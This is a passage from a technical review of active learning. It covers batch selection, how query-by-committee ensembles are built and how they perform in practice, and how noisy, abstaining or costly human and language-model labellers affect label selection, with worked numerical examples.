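Experts usually label items in batches, and the highest-scoring items may be almost identical. Suppose the pool contains two copies of the split item. Each scores 0.71 bits, so a learner that takes the two highest scores sends both to the expert. Together they yield only 0.88 bits, because the second label mostly confirms the first.

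*BatchBALD* (2019) scores the batch as a whole, using the joint entropy of all its labels instead of the sum of their separate entropies. Once the split item is in the batch, its copy would add 0.167 bits and the one-sided item 0.172, so BatchBALD picks the one-sided item second. An item with the predictions 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 would add the full 0.71 bits, because it divides the committee into different groups.

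The method builds the batch one item at a time, since comparing every possible batch would take too long. In the experiments it selected more varied items than BALD and gave better results. But an exact score has to cover every combination of labels, and there are 1,024 of these for ten yes-or-no items and about a million for twenty. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) presents an approximation that needs less computation for large batches.

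### When the answers are free text

All these scores assume a fixed list of labels, but language models answer in sentences, and differently worded sentences can mean the same thing. Suppose four models advise on a patient's medicines and answer "Stop the ibuprofen", "Discontinue ibuprofen", "Ibuprofen should be withdrawn" and "Stop the lisinopril". The vote entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four votes, if each answer counts as a separate label, but only 0.81 bits if answers are grouped by meaning, which makes the vote three to one.

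One test is to group two answers if each implies the other. "Stop the ibuprofen and repeat the blood test" implies "Stop the ibuprofen", but not the reverse. Whether they belong together depends on whether the blood test matters to the question. Another language model can group the answers, but its mistakes affect the disagreement score. Separating two equivalent answers wastes some of an expert's time, but merging "5 mg" with "50 mg" is worse because it hides a real disagreement.

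To compare probabilities as well as votes, the learner can sample several answers from each model and use the share that falls in each group as that model's prediction. If two models each recommend ibuprofen in half of their answers and lisinopril in the other half, the average divergence is zero. If one always recommends ibuprofen and the other always lisinopril, it is 1 bit. The uncertainty in the first case is usually attributed to randomness in the label, but it can also arise when a factual question has a single right answer that neither model knows. For such questions, the entropy of the average prediction is the safer sign that an expert could help, because it is 1 bit in both cases.

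Long answers raise another difficulty because they can agree on some claims and differ on others. The average divergence can't exceed log₂k bits for a committee of k equally weighted members, so two models score at most 1 bit whether their answers conflict on one claim or on twenty. A committee would need at least 2¹⁰, or 1,024, members for the score to fully reflect ten independent disputes. *Unsupervised Active Learning in Large Domains* (Steck and Jaakkola, 2013) studies a similar problem in networks of many variables and instead averages the divergence between pairs of members. This pairwise average adds up correctly over independent parts, even with two members, but it no longer measures information gain. Scoring each claim in a long answer separately also avoids the ceiling, and it shows the expert which claim is in dispute.

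## How committees are built and whether they save labels in practice

Query by committee needs random draws from the version space, which ordinary training does not supply. A practical committee approximates these draws with a small sample of models that are still consistent with the data. Its members should fit the labels about equally well and differ wherever the labels don't determine the answer. Much of the disagreement only reflects mistakes if some members fit badly, and members that are too similar agree even on items whose labels are still uncertain.

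Drawing committee members at random is easy for simple models. Dagan and Engelson's word tagger used counts, which determine how plausible each setting of its parameters is, so they could sample settings in proportion to their plausibility. Neural networks have no comparable formula, so the variation among committee members has to come from another source.

### Ways to make members differ

In 1998 Abe and Mamitsuka proposed varying the training data between members. In *bagging*, each member trains on its own resample of the labelled items, made by drawing n items with replacement from the n available. Each resample misses about 37% of the items on average, and different members miss different items. The members still use the same type of model, and a wrong label appears in nearly two thirds of the resamples. Each member also needs a full training run. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying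 Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) built committees of ten this way but left them out of the tests on their largest dataset because training them on it was impractical.

Bagging can also create disagreement by chance when labels are few. If a class has only two labelled examples, about one committee member in seven draws neither of them and can never predict that class, so its disagreement with the other members depends on random resampling.

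Abe and Mamitsuka's other method was *boosting*, which trains the members in sequence and gives more weight to items that earlier members got wrong. This makes the members differ more, but they can't be trained in parallel. A mislabelled item also tends to gain weight each round, because later members keep predicting a different label for it.

Melville and Mooney (2004) generated artificial inputs that resembled the data, labeled them to contradict the current committee's predictions, and trained the next member on these and the real labeled examples. If the new member made the committee less accurate on the real examples, they discarded it. The members therefore fit the known labels but disagree on other inputs, much as classifiers in a version space do. The method needs realistic artificial inputs, which are easier to generate for a table of measurements than for photographs or medical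 notes.

Training several large networks takes a lot of computation, so researchers looked for ways to form a committee from a single network. *Dropout* switches off a random selection of a network's units, and each selection gives a slightly different network. In *QBDC*, Ducoffe and Precioso (2015) trained one image classifier, made three copies with half the units switched off, and retrained only the last layer of each, because the copies might otherwise fit the known labels poorly. BALD with dropout needs even less computation because it runs the same network several times with different units off and retrains nothing. The committee members take their remaining weights from the same trained network, so they are likely to share any mistakes in the features it has learned.

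Beluch and colleagues (2018) used a committee of separately trained networks for image classification. Each member starts from different random weights and needs a full training run. The members share only their labels and their design. Members differ less when they all start from the same pretrained model, because only the small part added for the new task starts with random weights.

Nguyen and colleagues build their committee from every small decision tree whose loss, a combined penalty for errors and size, is within a margin ε of the best. Such a collection of near-optimal models is called a Rashomon set. It resembles a version space that tolerates noisy labels, and it excludes the poor trees that a random forest, the usual committee of randomised trees, keeps. The trees are nearly identical if ε is very small, but the set includes poor trees if ε is large. Listing every tree is also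 slow. An average run took about three minutes on the simplest dataset and eight and a half hours on the slowest, even though they had cut the slowest dataset to 200 rows.

### Experiments in which committees did well

The early savings on text were modest. In Nigam's experiment, the committee that filtered a stream needed only eight fewer labels than random selection.

Ducoffe and Precioso reported a much larger gain on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They started with 2,000 random labels, added 200 at a time and stopped before 15,000, which is 30% of the training images. Networks trained on the dropout committee's choices averaged 1.10% error over five runs, against 2.13% for random choice. However, the same network trained on all 50,000 labels had an error of 1.38%. A network trained on every label should do at least as well as one trained on under a third of them, so the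 training settings probably raised its error and may have raised the random baseline's too. These label counts also leave out the 10,000 labelled images used to decide when to stop training.

Nguyen and colleagues tested their trees on five small datasets, starting with 19 to 32 labels and a pool of 78 to 128 items. They measured F1, which combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. The Rashomon committees consistently beat a committee of 100 random-forest trees, by up to 20% on an artificial problem called MONK-1. Part of that gain may come from better trees rather than the choice of items, because the Rashomon committee also makes the final predictions. Removing duplicate trees, the idea behind the method, didn't raise accuracy, and the version that kept duplicates was sometimes slightly better.

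As labels accumulated, the number of distinct trees on some of these datasets fell to one. With only one distinct tree, the committee cannot rank the remaining items by disagreement, so users would have to widen ε, choose items at random or stop labeling.

The largest saving comes from chemistry. An interatomic potential is a fast model that predicts a molecule's energy from the positions of its atoms, and each of its training labels requires a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. In *Less is more* (2018), Smith, Nebgen and colleagues used five networks to decide which calculations to run. Each network trained with a different fifth of the data held out, so any two shared three quarters of their training data. For each candidate structure, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the five predictions by the square root of the number of atoms, and ran the calculation if the result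 exceeded 0.23 kcal/mol.

The committee also helped generate the candidates. In one procedure, its networks drove a short simulation of a molecule while the temperature rose from 300 to 1,000 kelvin. The simulation stopped as soon as the networks disagreed, and the structure at that moment was passed to the quantum-mechanical calculation.

Smith and colleagues checked beforehand that disagreement tracked error. On a set of randomly generated structures with known energies, the threshold flagged 58%, including 98% of those with large errors. The typical error was 7.4 kcal/mol on the flagged structures and 1.5 kcal/mol on the rest. More than half of the flagged structures had acceptable errors, so the committee was better at identifying structures that needed no further work than at pinpointing the bad ones.

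Their earlier potential, ANI-1, was trained on 22 million structures. The new one overtook it with about 2 million and beat it on every benchmark with 5.5 million. Some of the later improvement came from adding new kinds of molecules to the pool, such as small protein fragments. A fairer comparison uses an intermediate version trained on 1.8 million structures, all from molecules smaller than the largest in ANI-1. It still matched or beat ANI-1 on most measures. However, the baseline is an older dataset rather than a random draw from the same generator, and the researchers used five of the six benchmarks to monitor progress.

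Training the committee took little computation by comparison. At the reported 40 minutes per million structures, training five networks on the final dataset takes about 18 hours on one graphics processor. Averaging their predictions also reduced the energy error by 17%.

Physicists have since used committees in similar situations. *Active Learning in Physics* (Ding, Martín-Guerrero and colleagues, 2023) describes committees used to choose plasma simulations and to search the 19-dimensional parameter space of a theory of new particles. In both cases the oracle is a computation that gives consistent answers.

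### Text classification

Results for text are much weaker. Lowell and colleagues compared random choice with uncertainty sampling, bagged committees and dropout committees on four datasets. The classifiers were a support vector machine (a linear method), a convolutional neural network and a recurrent neural network. They averaged ten runs, each starting with a random 2.5% of the pool. The table shows how often each method beat random choice when the same model chose the examples to label and learned from them, out of six cases per dataset (three classifiers at two training-set sizes).

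| Dataset | Labels, about | Bagged committee better than random | One model's uncertainty better than random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 850 and 1,700 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Subjective or objective statements | 800 and 1,600 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Questions by topic (TREC) | 480 and 950 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Customer reviews | 300 and 600 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The committee beat random choice in 12 of 24 comparisons, and uncertainty sampling beat it in 17. Uncertainty sampling, which used a single model, also beat the committee in 17 of the 24 cases and tied in one, although the committee needed ten times as many models. Most of the differences are below one percentage point, so individual wins mean little, but there is no sign that training the extra models helped.

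Ding and colleagues say that, in their experience, committees usually beat uncertainty sampling when labels are limited. The text results are evidence against that as a general rule. Even seemingly minor design choices affected the outcome. Lowell and colleagues' initial results differed greatly from those of an earlier study with a similar set-up, and they traced much of the gap to different pretrained word vectors.

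Committees did better at marking the names of people, places and organisations in Reuters news. With 10% of the pool labelled, the committee's choices raised a simple tagger's F1 from 69.2 to 70.3 and a neural tagger's from 87.4 to 87.7. The gains persisted at 20%. Selection may have helped here because most words in a news story aren't names, so a random sentence often contains little for the tagger to learn from.

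### Labels chosen for one model and used by another

Labeled data usually stays in use after the model that selected it has been replaced. Lowell and colleagues therefore trained each type of text classifier on examples that another type had selected. Across all selection methods, this beat training on randomly chosen examples in only 37.5% of cases. For bagged committees, their results show an improvement in 15 of 48 cases.

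Some of the losses were large. On customer reviews, the convolutional network reached 74.1% accuracy when trained on about 600 reviews chosen at random, but only 65.2% when a committee of recurrent networks chose the same number. A project that switched from recurrent to convolutional networks would have done better to choose its reviews at random. Named-entity recognition was again the exception, since labels chosen by one tagger also helped the other.

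A committee picks items that are hard for its own kind of model, so the labeled set no longer resembles the data it was drawn from. The importance weights proposed by Beygelzimer and colleagues can't correct for this if the learner always takes the highest-scoring items, because the other items then have no chance of being selected.

### Disputed items that no label settles

Committees can also use up labels on items that the model cannot learn. In *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021), Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues tested dropout committees, uncertainty sampling and methods that seek varied items on visual question answering, in which a program answers questions about photographs. They used five models and four datasets of about 4,000 to 900,000 questions. No method beat random choice, except for a slight gain from uncertainty sampling with one model on a small dataset, and several combinations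 did worse.

To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the whole pool and recorded its confidence in the correct answer to each question throughout training. For 25% to 30% of the questions, confidence stayed low. Some of these questions required reading a word on a sign or knowing what a car's emblem stands for, and others had several right answers, such as "What is on the shelf?" The active learners requested labels for many of these questions early and moved on to easier ones only when few were left.

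Averaging over committee members doesn't prevent this. Members that cannot read the sign may guess differently, and the score then counts their disagreement as uncertainty that a label could remove, which is true in principle but only for a model that can read.

When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, mostly hopeless questions, active learning became two to three times as label-efficient as random choice. Removing a quarter helped less, and removing a tenth less still. The experiment supports their explanation but doesn't offer a solution, because they needed all the labels to find the hopeless questions. Active learning also had little room to save labels on the largest set of human-written questions, where doubling the labels from 200,000 to 400,000 raised accuracy by only 2%.

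### When the first committee is too poor

A committee trained on very few labels may be barely better than guessing. Its members then disagree about almost everything, so ranking items by disagreement gives mostly noise. Ding and colleagues point out that such a committee selects items no better than random choice and can do worse. Researchers call this the *cold-start problem*.

In both of the neural-network experiments above, the committee did worse than random choice when it had few labels. Ducoffe and Precioso's committee, which started with 2,000 random labels, trailed random choice for the first few rounds, and they suspected that it had picked outliers. When they also used dropout to train the parent network, the committee gave no useful guidance until it had about 6,000 labels. On the TREC questions, the committee of convolutional networks reached 62.8% accuracy with about 480 labels,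 against 70.9% for random choice, and it was still more than two points behind at 950. Each run started with about 120 labels, and the rarest of the six topics makes up 1.6% of the questions, so the first committee had seen about two examples of that topic.

Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*, argue that poor experiments exaggerate both the failures and the successes of active learning. Most studies use balanced data, a single starting budget, a single batch size and an untuned classifier, and ignore other ways to use unlabelled data. A tuned network trained on 200 labelled images reached about 44% accuracy, while an earlier study needed 1,000 to reach that level. Tuning used a further 250 labelled images, but the total of 450 was still less than half the earlier number. A selection method that appears to halve the labels an untuned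 network needs may therefore save fewer labels than tuning would.

In tests on five image datasets, Lüth and colleagues found few cold-start failures even with five starting labels per class, but the dropout committee was one of the exceptions. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it did worse than random choice at about 2,000 labels when it started from a pretrained network and chose 500 or 1,000 items at a time. With batches of 50 it only matched random choice, and smaller batches require more rounds of retraining. On photographs of skin lesions, a dropout committee was the best method they tested.

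BADGE, which combines a single network's uncertainty with a preference for varied items, did at least as well as random choice in every setting Lüth and colleagues tested. For their committees, they applied dropout only just before the network's final layers, so the members shared almost everything they had learned. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against this kind of committee, which takes little compute, than against committees of separately trained networks, which they didn't test.

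### Committees of pretrained models

Most projects now fine-tune a pretrained model. Pretraining makes a few randomly chosen labels more useful, which leaves less for selection to add. In Lüth and colleagues' experiments, pretraining on unlabelled images consistently improved accuracy but reduced the advantage of active learning. Karamcheti and colleagues saw a similar effect with a model pretrained on images and text. On a small set of sports questions, active learning roughly matched random choice with simpler models, but every selection method they ran on the pretrained model did worse than random choice.

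Jukić (2025), in *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, reports more favourable results for language models. He combined active learning with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which freezes the pretrained model and trains only a small set of added parameters. With few labels, parameter-efficient fine-tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning, most of all when combined with active learning. He also developed a stopping rule for training that needs no labelled validation set, which would remove one of the hidden labelling requirements in the image experiments.

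With this technique, each additional committee member takes little compute to train and little storage. But the members would all rely on the same frozen model, so they would be unlikely to reveal its errors. Fine-tuning several different pretrained models takes more compute and storage, but makes the members more likely to differ.

### Checking progress without spending the savings

A team cannot easily tell whether its committee is working. To compare two selection methods on a new dataset, it would have to label the items each one chooses, and labeling the second set would use up the savings. Lüth and colleagues call this the validation paradox. They chose their settings on three datasets and then applied them unchanged to two others. On one of these, a set of traffic-camera images, the dropout committee with pretraining did worse than random selection, and the first three datasets had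 given no way to predict this.

The labels the committee has already requested are a poor guide to accuracy because they overrepresent difficult items. Kottke, Schellinger and colleagues (2019) compared existing ways to estimate accuracy during active learning in *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime* and found none reliable. A random test set gives an unbiased estimate, but measuring an accuracy of about 70% to within two percentage points takes roughly 2,000 random labels, more than any training set in the text experiments contained.

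### Conditions that favour a committee

Committees are most likely to beat random selection when most of the pool is redundant and informative items are rare. The molecular structures fit this description, as do datasets with very unequal classes, where Lüth and colleagues found that active learning in general helped most. The labels should also be consistent, the model should be able to learn nearly everything in the pool, and the same type of model should be used to choose which items to label and to train on them. The text and photograph experiments that went badly each violated at least one of these conditions.

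A committee is harder to justify over a single model's uncertainty. In classification, the single model already gives a probability for each label without extra computation, and in the text experiments those probabilities were usually the better guide to which examples to label. An ordinary network that predicts an energy or a temperature returns only a number, with no indication of how far off it might be. The spread of a committee's predictions gives that indication, and training five networks adds relatively little work when each label takes hours of computing or a morning of an expert's time. A committee can also catch confident mistakes that a single model would never query, as in Dasgupta's four-group example, provided that its members don't all make them.

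The number of labels needed to get past the cold start depends on the number of classes, how rare the rarest class is, and the quality of the model. Smith and colleagues' preliminary check is a more direct test. A project labels some random items, keeps them out of training, and sees whether the committee errs more often on the items its members disagree about. If it errs on 40% of the disputed items and 10% of the others, 50 labels of each kind are enough to show the difference. If the two rates are similar, random labels are the better choice for now. A higher error rate on disputed items doesn't guarantee that labeling them will help, because the test would give the same result for the unreadable signs in Karamcheti and colleagues' photographs. To rule out such cases, the project has to retrain on some of the disputed items and check whether errors on similar items fall.

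## Human experts who err, abstain and cost money

*Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes Baum and Lang's 1992 experiment with computer-generated characters, in which a typical query was a blur midway between a 5 and a 7 and people's answers were very inconsistent. The paper adds that psychologists have found people are usually inconsistent about exactly where everyday categories end, too. A learner that searches for the boundary of a category therefore asks people about the cases they are worst at judging.

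Choosing among real items, as query by committee does, only partly solves this. A real image does at least show a character, but the committee still picks the 5 that looks most like a 7. Models that learned from human labels tend to differ on ambiguous items, and people often find the same items ambiguous. (There are exceptions. A committee may dispute an item only because the training data contained nothing like it, and a person may label that item at a glance.)

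Suppose that 90% of a pool is clear and 10% is borderline, and that an expert mislabels 2% of the clear items and 30% of the borderline ones. The expert's error rate on random items is 4.8%. If 80% of the committee's queries are borderline items, 24.4% of the labels it receives are wrong. A team that tests its experts on random items would underestimate the noise in its training labels by a factor of about five.

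Real experts have none of the four traits that active learning usually assumes in an oracle. Donmez and Carbonell (2008), in *Proactive learning*, list these as infallible, indefatigable (it always answers), individual (there is only one) and insensitive to costs.

### Mistakes that come back when the question does

If an expert's errors are independent, the learner can ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. Angluin and colleagues study the harder case of *persistent* errors, in which the same question always gets the same answer. A radiologist who mistakes a shadow for a tumour will probably do so again when shown the same scan.

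To find persistent errors, the learner has to compare answers about related items. In the cut-off problem, one positive label at 0.20 among negative labels from 0.10 to 0.35 looks like a mistake. This comparison works only for scattered errors. If the true cut-off is 0.37 and the expert calls everything up to 0.45 negative, the labels fit a cut-off of 0.45 perfectly, so the learner can't detect the error from them.

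Refusals do less harm than wrong answers. Angluin and colleagues prove this in a setting where the learner can also submit a complete rule and get back a counterexample if the rule is wrong. If a learner can efficiently identify a class of rules despite persistent wrong answers, it can also do so despite persistent refusals. Whether the reverse holds was an open problem, but they found a class that takes vastly more questions to learn with wrong answers than with refusals. A "don't know" button is therefore useful, as long as labellers use it when they would otherwise guess.

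### What a refusal reveals

Angluin and colleagues also let the final classifier assign either label to items the expert refused to label. They reasoned that if no person can tell whether a blurred digit is a 5 or a 7, it doesn't matter which label the classifier gives it.

Refusals can even help the learner find the boundary. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) analyses this for labellers who both err and abstain more often as items get closer to the boundary. Suppose that an expert, asked about an item at a small distance w from the boundary, answers with probability 2w and is then right with probability 1/2 + w. At a distance of 0.01, she answers one question in 50 and is right 51% of the time. Telling 51% from 50% takes about 10,000 answers, so the learner would need about 500,000 questions to work out which side of the boundary the item is on.

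The pattern of refusals gives the same information much sooner. The expert answers 4% of questions at a distance of 0.02 and 2% at 0.01, and about 600 questions at each point are enough to tell these rates apart. The cut-off lies in the direction where refusals become more common. Yan and his co-authors prove that an algorithm that uses refusals this way needs close to the fewest possible questions under certain conditions, and that it needs fewer when the labeller is better informed. The method fails if experts skip items for other reasons, such as a long document or the end of a shift.

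People also change their minds about what they can answer. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* models experts who abstain on a difficult kind of item until they have seen enough examples to decide how to label it. If each example gives an expert a one in ten chance of deciding, the first ten or so requests typically yield no label, and a learner that stops asking about that kind of item after three refusals would give up too early. The paper shows that active learning still works with such experts, but it needs extra requests, and how many depends on when the expert decides.

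### The price of an answer

Most results in active learning count labels, as if each took the same effort. *Active Learning with Real Annotation Costs* (Settles, Craven and Friedland, 2008) reports how long people took on four real labelling tasks. In some tasks the time varied considerably between items, and it also depended on who did the labelling. A learner that ignored these differences could do no better than random selection when measured by time instead of labels. For example, if disputed items take three minutes each and random ones take one, a learner that needs half as many labels takes 50% more time. In the same study, a model could sometimes predict how long an item would take, so a learner can account for that time when choosing items.

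Donmez and Carbonell's proactive learning chooses the item and the labeller together, by expected value per unit of cost. When the risk is a refusal, the simplest version of the rule gives each pair of an item x and a labeller k the score

P(k answers x) × V(x) / C(x, k),

where V(x) is the value of the label, such as its expected information gain, and C(x, k) is what k charges for the attempt. The learner requests the label with the highest score, updates its models and scores all the pairs again until the budget runs out. The table applies the rule to two medical images and two doctors.

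| Item and labeller | Chance of an answer | Value of the label, bits | Cost | Bits per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine image, junior doctor | 0.95 | 0.3 | $2 | 0.143 |
| Routine image, specialist | 0.95 | 0.3 | $8 | 0.036 |
| Disputed image, junior doctor | 0.20 | 0.7 | $2 | 0.070 |
| Disputed image, specialist | 0.95 | 0.7 | $8 | 0.083 |

Ordinary active learning would request a label for the disputed image. Proactive learning starts by having the junior doctor label the routine images, because this yields more information for the money. As the models improve, routine labels become less informative. Once a routine label provides less than about 0.175 bits, having the specialist label the disputed images takes priority.

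Wrong answers require a different calculation. If the models are evenly split on a yes-or-no item, a label that is right with probability p yields 1 − H(p) bits, where H is the entropy. A labeller who is right 95% of the time provides 0.71 bits and one who is right 70% of the time provides 0.12, so the better labeller is worth about six times the fee on such an item. Multiplying V(x) by the probability of a correct answer would give a coin toss half the value of a perfect label, although the toss contains no information.

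In practice nobody knows these probabilities at the start. If a labeller is right around 70% of the time, measuring that accuracy to within five percentage points takes over 300 items with known answers, more than many projects can spare. *Efficiently Learning the Accuracy of Labeling Sources for Selective Sampling* instead learns how reliable each labeller is while choosing items for the classifier. The rule also scores one purchase at a time, ignoring its effect on later ones. *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning* plans the whole budget as a sequence of decisions, so the value of an early request can include what it reveals about the labeller.

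### Three votes of 70%

Several non-experts can cost less than one expert, as *Active Learning from Crowds* (2011) points out, and a team can combine their labels by majority vote. If three labellers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

Voting among three labellers raises the accuracy from 70% to 78.4%, and five labellers would reach 83.7%. But these figures assume that labellers err independently, and labellers who share a textbook, a set of instructions or an optical illusion don't. If all three always give the same answer, the vote is right 70% of the time and the second and third labels add nothing.

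The common case is worse in one respect. Suppose 60% of the items are easy and 40% are deceptive, and each labeller is right on 90% of the easy items but only 40% of the deceptive ones. Each labeller's overall accuracy is still 70%, even if the labellers' mistakes on any one item are independent.

| How mistakes arise | One labeller | Majority of three | Majority of very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 70% | 78.4% | nearly 100% |
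| Always together | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Mostly on deceptive items | 70% | 72.4% | 60% |

A majority vote of three labellers is right 97% of the time on the easy items but 35% of the time on the deceptive ones, where a single labeller is right more often. Adding more votes on the deceptive items makes the wrong answer more likely to win. If a committee of models sends mostly deceptive items to the crowd, extra votes would therefore make the labels less accurate.

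A simple majority vote can also be less accurate than the best labeller alone. If one labeller is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time, the majority of their independent votes is correct 86.8% of the time. The best rule for independent votes weights each one by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the labeller's probability of being right. This gives 2.2 to the first labeller and 0.85 to each of the others, so it takes three of the weaker labellers to overrule the stronger one.

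### Another label or another item

On a fixed budget, labelling an item again means labelling one fewer new item. In *Get Another Label?* (2008), Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis compared relabelling with labelling new items and found that repeated labels can improve both the labels and the model trained on them, but not always. Relabelling helps most when labels are noisy and new items cost something to obtain or prepare.

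By the formula above, a label with 70% accuracy carries up to 0.119 bits, and a majority vote of three such labels, with 78.4% accuracy, carries up to 0.247. If items are free, labeling new ones gives more information, provided the learner can cope with 30% noise: 300 labels give about 36 bits when spread over 300 items, but about 25 when grouped in threes on 100 items. If preparing an item costs $9 and each label costs $1, repeated labels give more information for the same money. For $120, one label each for 12 items gives 1.4 bits, while three each for 10 items gives 2.5 bits.

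Sheng and his co-authors got better results when they chose which items to relabel than when they treated all items alike. If each vote has a 70% chance of being right and both answers are equally likely beforehand, a label that wins all three votes is right with a probability of 93%. A label that wins two to one is right with a probability of only 70%, because two of the votes cancel out, so the split item has more to gain from a fourth vote. An item with a unanimous label can still deserve another look if a model trained on the rest of the data confidently predicts the opposite. Sheng and his co-authors used both the votes and the model's predictions to choose items.

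### A cheap labeller and an expensive one

A cheaper labeller can also save an expert's time by handling the items on which the two would agree. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015), in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*, give the example of medical residents who diagnose common cases correctly but miss certain rare ones. Their algorithm trains a second classifier, the *difference classifier*, to predict when the weak labeller would disagree with the expert. If it predicts disagreement, the algorithm sends the item to the expert. Otherwise, the item goes to the weak labeller.

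If the difference classifier predicts a difference where there is none, it wastes one expert label. Missing a real difference is much worse, because it puts the resident's wrong label into the training data. If this happens systematically, the final classifier learns the resident's mistakes however much data it gets. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore cap the rate of missed differences at a very low level and, within that limit, minimise the number of items sent to the expert.

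They also save labels by training the difference classifier only on the region of disagreement, since the learner deduces the labels outside it. Suppose that region covers 5% of the data and the learner can accept wrong labels on 0.1% of all items. The difference classifier may miss real differences on up to 2% of the items in the region. As the region shrinks, the algorithm trains a new difference classifier at each stage.

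Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of expert labels is at most

s × d(η²/ε² + 1) + θ × d′(η/ε + 1).

Here d is the VC dimension of the main hypothesis class, d′ that of the difference classifiers, η the error of the best classifier and ε the excess error. The quantity s resembles the disagreement coefficient θ but counts only the disputed items that go to the expert, so it never exceeds θ. The second term comes from training the difference classifiers.

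If d = d′ = 10, θ = 5 and η = 0.05, and the weak labeller can handle nine tenths of the disputed items (so s = 0.5), the expression gives 430 expert labels for an excess error ε of 0.01, compared with 1,300 for the expert alone. For an ε of 0.001, it gives about 15,000 compared with 125,000. The saving grows because the number of expert labels needed for the difference classifiers rises only in proportion to 1/ε.

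All of this depends on the weak labeller being reliable near the decision boundary, where the requests fall. A resident who is right on 95% of all patients, but no better than chance on the borderline ones, saves the expert almost no work. The weak labeller can now also be a language model. FutureSearch's *Replacing human data labeling with LLMs in active learning* describes an experiment in which a language model replaced the human annotator and labelled the 20 most uncertain texts in each round of a 14-class task. Zhang and Chaudhuri's argument applies to language models too. Unless an expert checks some of the uncertain items, the classifier will learn any mistake that the language model makes consistently.

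### Asking for more than a label

A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, however long the expert spends on it. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) try two more informative kinds of question for classifying words as positive or negative. In one, the person picks the most positive (or most negative) of several words and labels it. In the other, the person ranks all the words and marks where the positive ones end. With four words, there are 24 orders and five places for the mark, or 120 possible answers, so an answer can carry up to 6.9 bits.

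To interpret such answers, the method assumes that the more strongly positive or negative people find a word, the further it lies from the classifier's boundary. The researchers confirmed that this roughly holds for several existing numerical representations of words and images. They chose the words for each question by the average divergence among a committee of classifiers sampled from the current estimate. This steers the learner away from neutral words such as "table".

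Simulated annotators based on human ratings gave the answers in the learning experiments, but the response times came from real people, 83 for picking and 63 for ranking. The table combines the two sources. Its last two columns show the number of questions multiplied by the time per question and by the number of words per question.

| Question | Questions to reach 75% accuracy | Seconds per question | Total minutes | Words shown |
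|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.4 | 95 | 1,310 |
| Pick one of four and label it | 468 | 6.5 | 51 | 1,872 |
| Rank four and mark the boundary | 191 | 17.3 | 55 | 764 |

Ranking cuts the number of questions by 85% but the time by only about 42%. Picking needs more than twice as many questions as ranking but is slightly faster overall. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues therefore propose choosing questions by bits of information per second. With their interface, this criterion favoured rankings of ten words and reduced the total time by more than 57% compared with active learning from labels alone.

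The last column may matter more for slower work. People take in a word at once, but a radiologist has to study each scan. If reading the items takes nearly all the time, picking one scan out of four would be slower than labelling single scans, while ranking would still save about 40%. The simulation also leaves out fatigue, which a long series of ten-item rankings seems likely to cause.

### A few hundred expert labels at Google

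Google Research's *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025) reports a case in which expert labels replaced crowd labels for detecting unsafe advertisements, such as clickbait. Policy changes and new kinds of ads can make old training data useless, so the company wants to retrain on as few labels as possible.

A language model first labels a large pool of ads from instructions and at most a few examples. The engineers then cluster the ads labelled clickbait and the ads labelled benign separately, and look for overlaps between the two kinds of cluster. Similar ads have received opposite labels there, so the labels are probably unreliable. Experts label ads from these overlaps, the engineers fine-tune the model on some of the answers and evaluate it on others, and the cycle repeats until agreement with the experts stops improving. The process uses conflicts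 between one model's labels for similar items in place of a committee. Like other single-model methods, it can miss confident mistakes, such as a separate group of clickbait ads that the model uniformly labels benign.

According to a summary that joejoe1313 (2025) published under the same title, the comparison models learned from about 100,000 crowd labels, while the new process used about 250 to 450 expert labels over five or six rounds. With a model of 3.25 billion parameters, agreement with the experts was 55% to 65% higher. The experiment reduced the number of labels by a factor of roughly 200 to 400. The 10,000 in the title refers to the largest reduction in production systems. The saving in money is smaller in both cases because expert labels cost more. If each cost 50 times as much as a crowd label, 450 expert labels would cost the same as 22,500 crowd labels.

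The engineers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa because, as thenote.app's summary explains, the true label of an ad is often ambiguous. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The correction for chance agreement is essential here because fewer than 1% of ads in live traffic are clickbait, so a model that calls every ad benign would agree with an expert on over 99% of them yet have a kappa of zero. A 60% gain in kappa is relative, so it could mean a rise from 0.2 to 0.32, which is still poor agreement, or from 0.5 to 0.8.

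The design can't separate the gain due to selection from the gain due to label quality, because the experts replaced the crowd at the same time as the confusing ads replaced the large general set. Two more groups would have separated them: one with expert labels on a few hundred ads chosen without regard to confusion, and one with crowd labels on the confusing ads. Label quality almost certainly accounts for some of the gain, because a model trained on 100,000 crowd labels learns the crowd's view of clickbait, and the comparison scored it against the experts' view. More crowd labels would not have brought it any closer to that view. Selection probably made it possible to learn the experts' view from so few labels, since fewer than five of 450 ads drawn at random from live traffic would be clickbait, too few to learn from. But balancing the two classes, using the language model's first labels,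 might have achieved a good part of that without any search for confusing cases.

### When both experts are right

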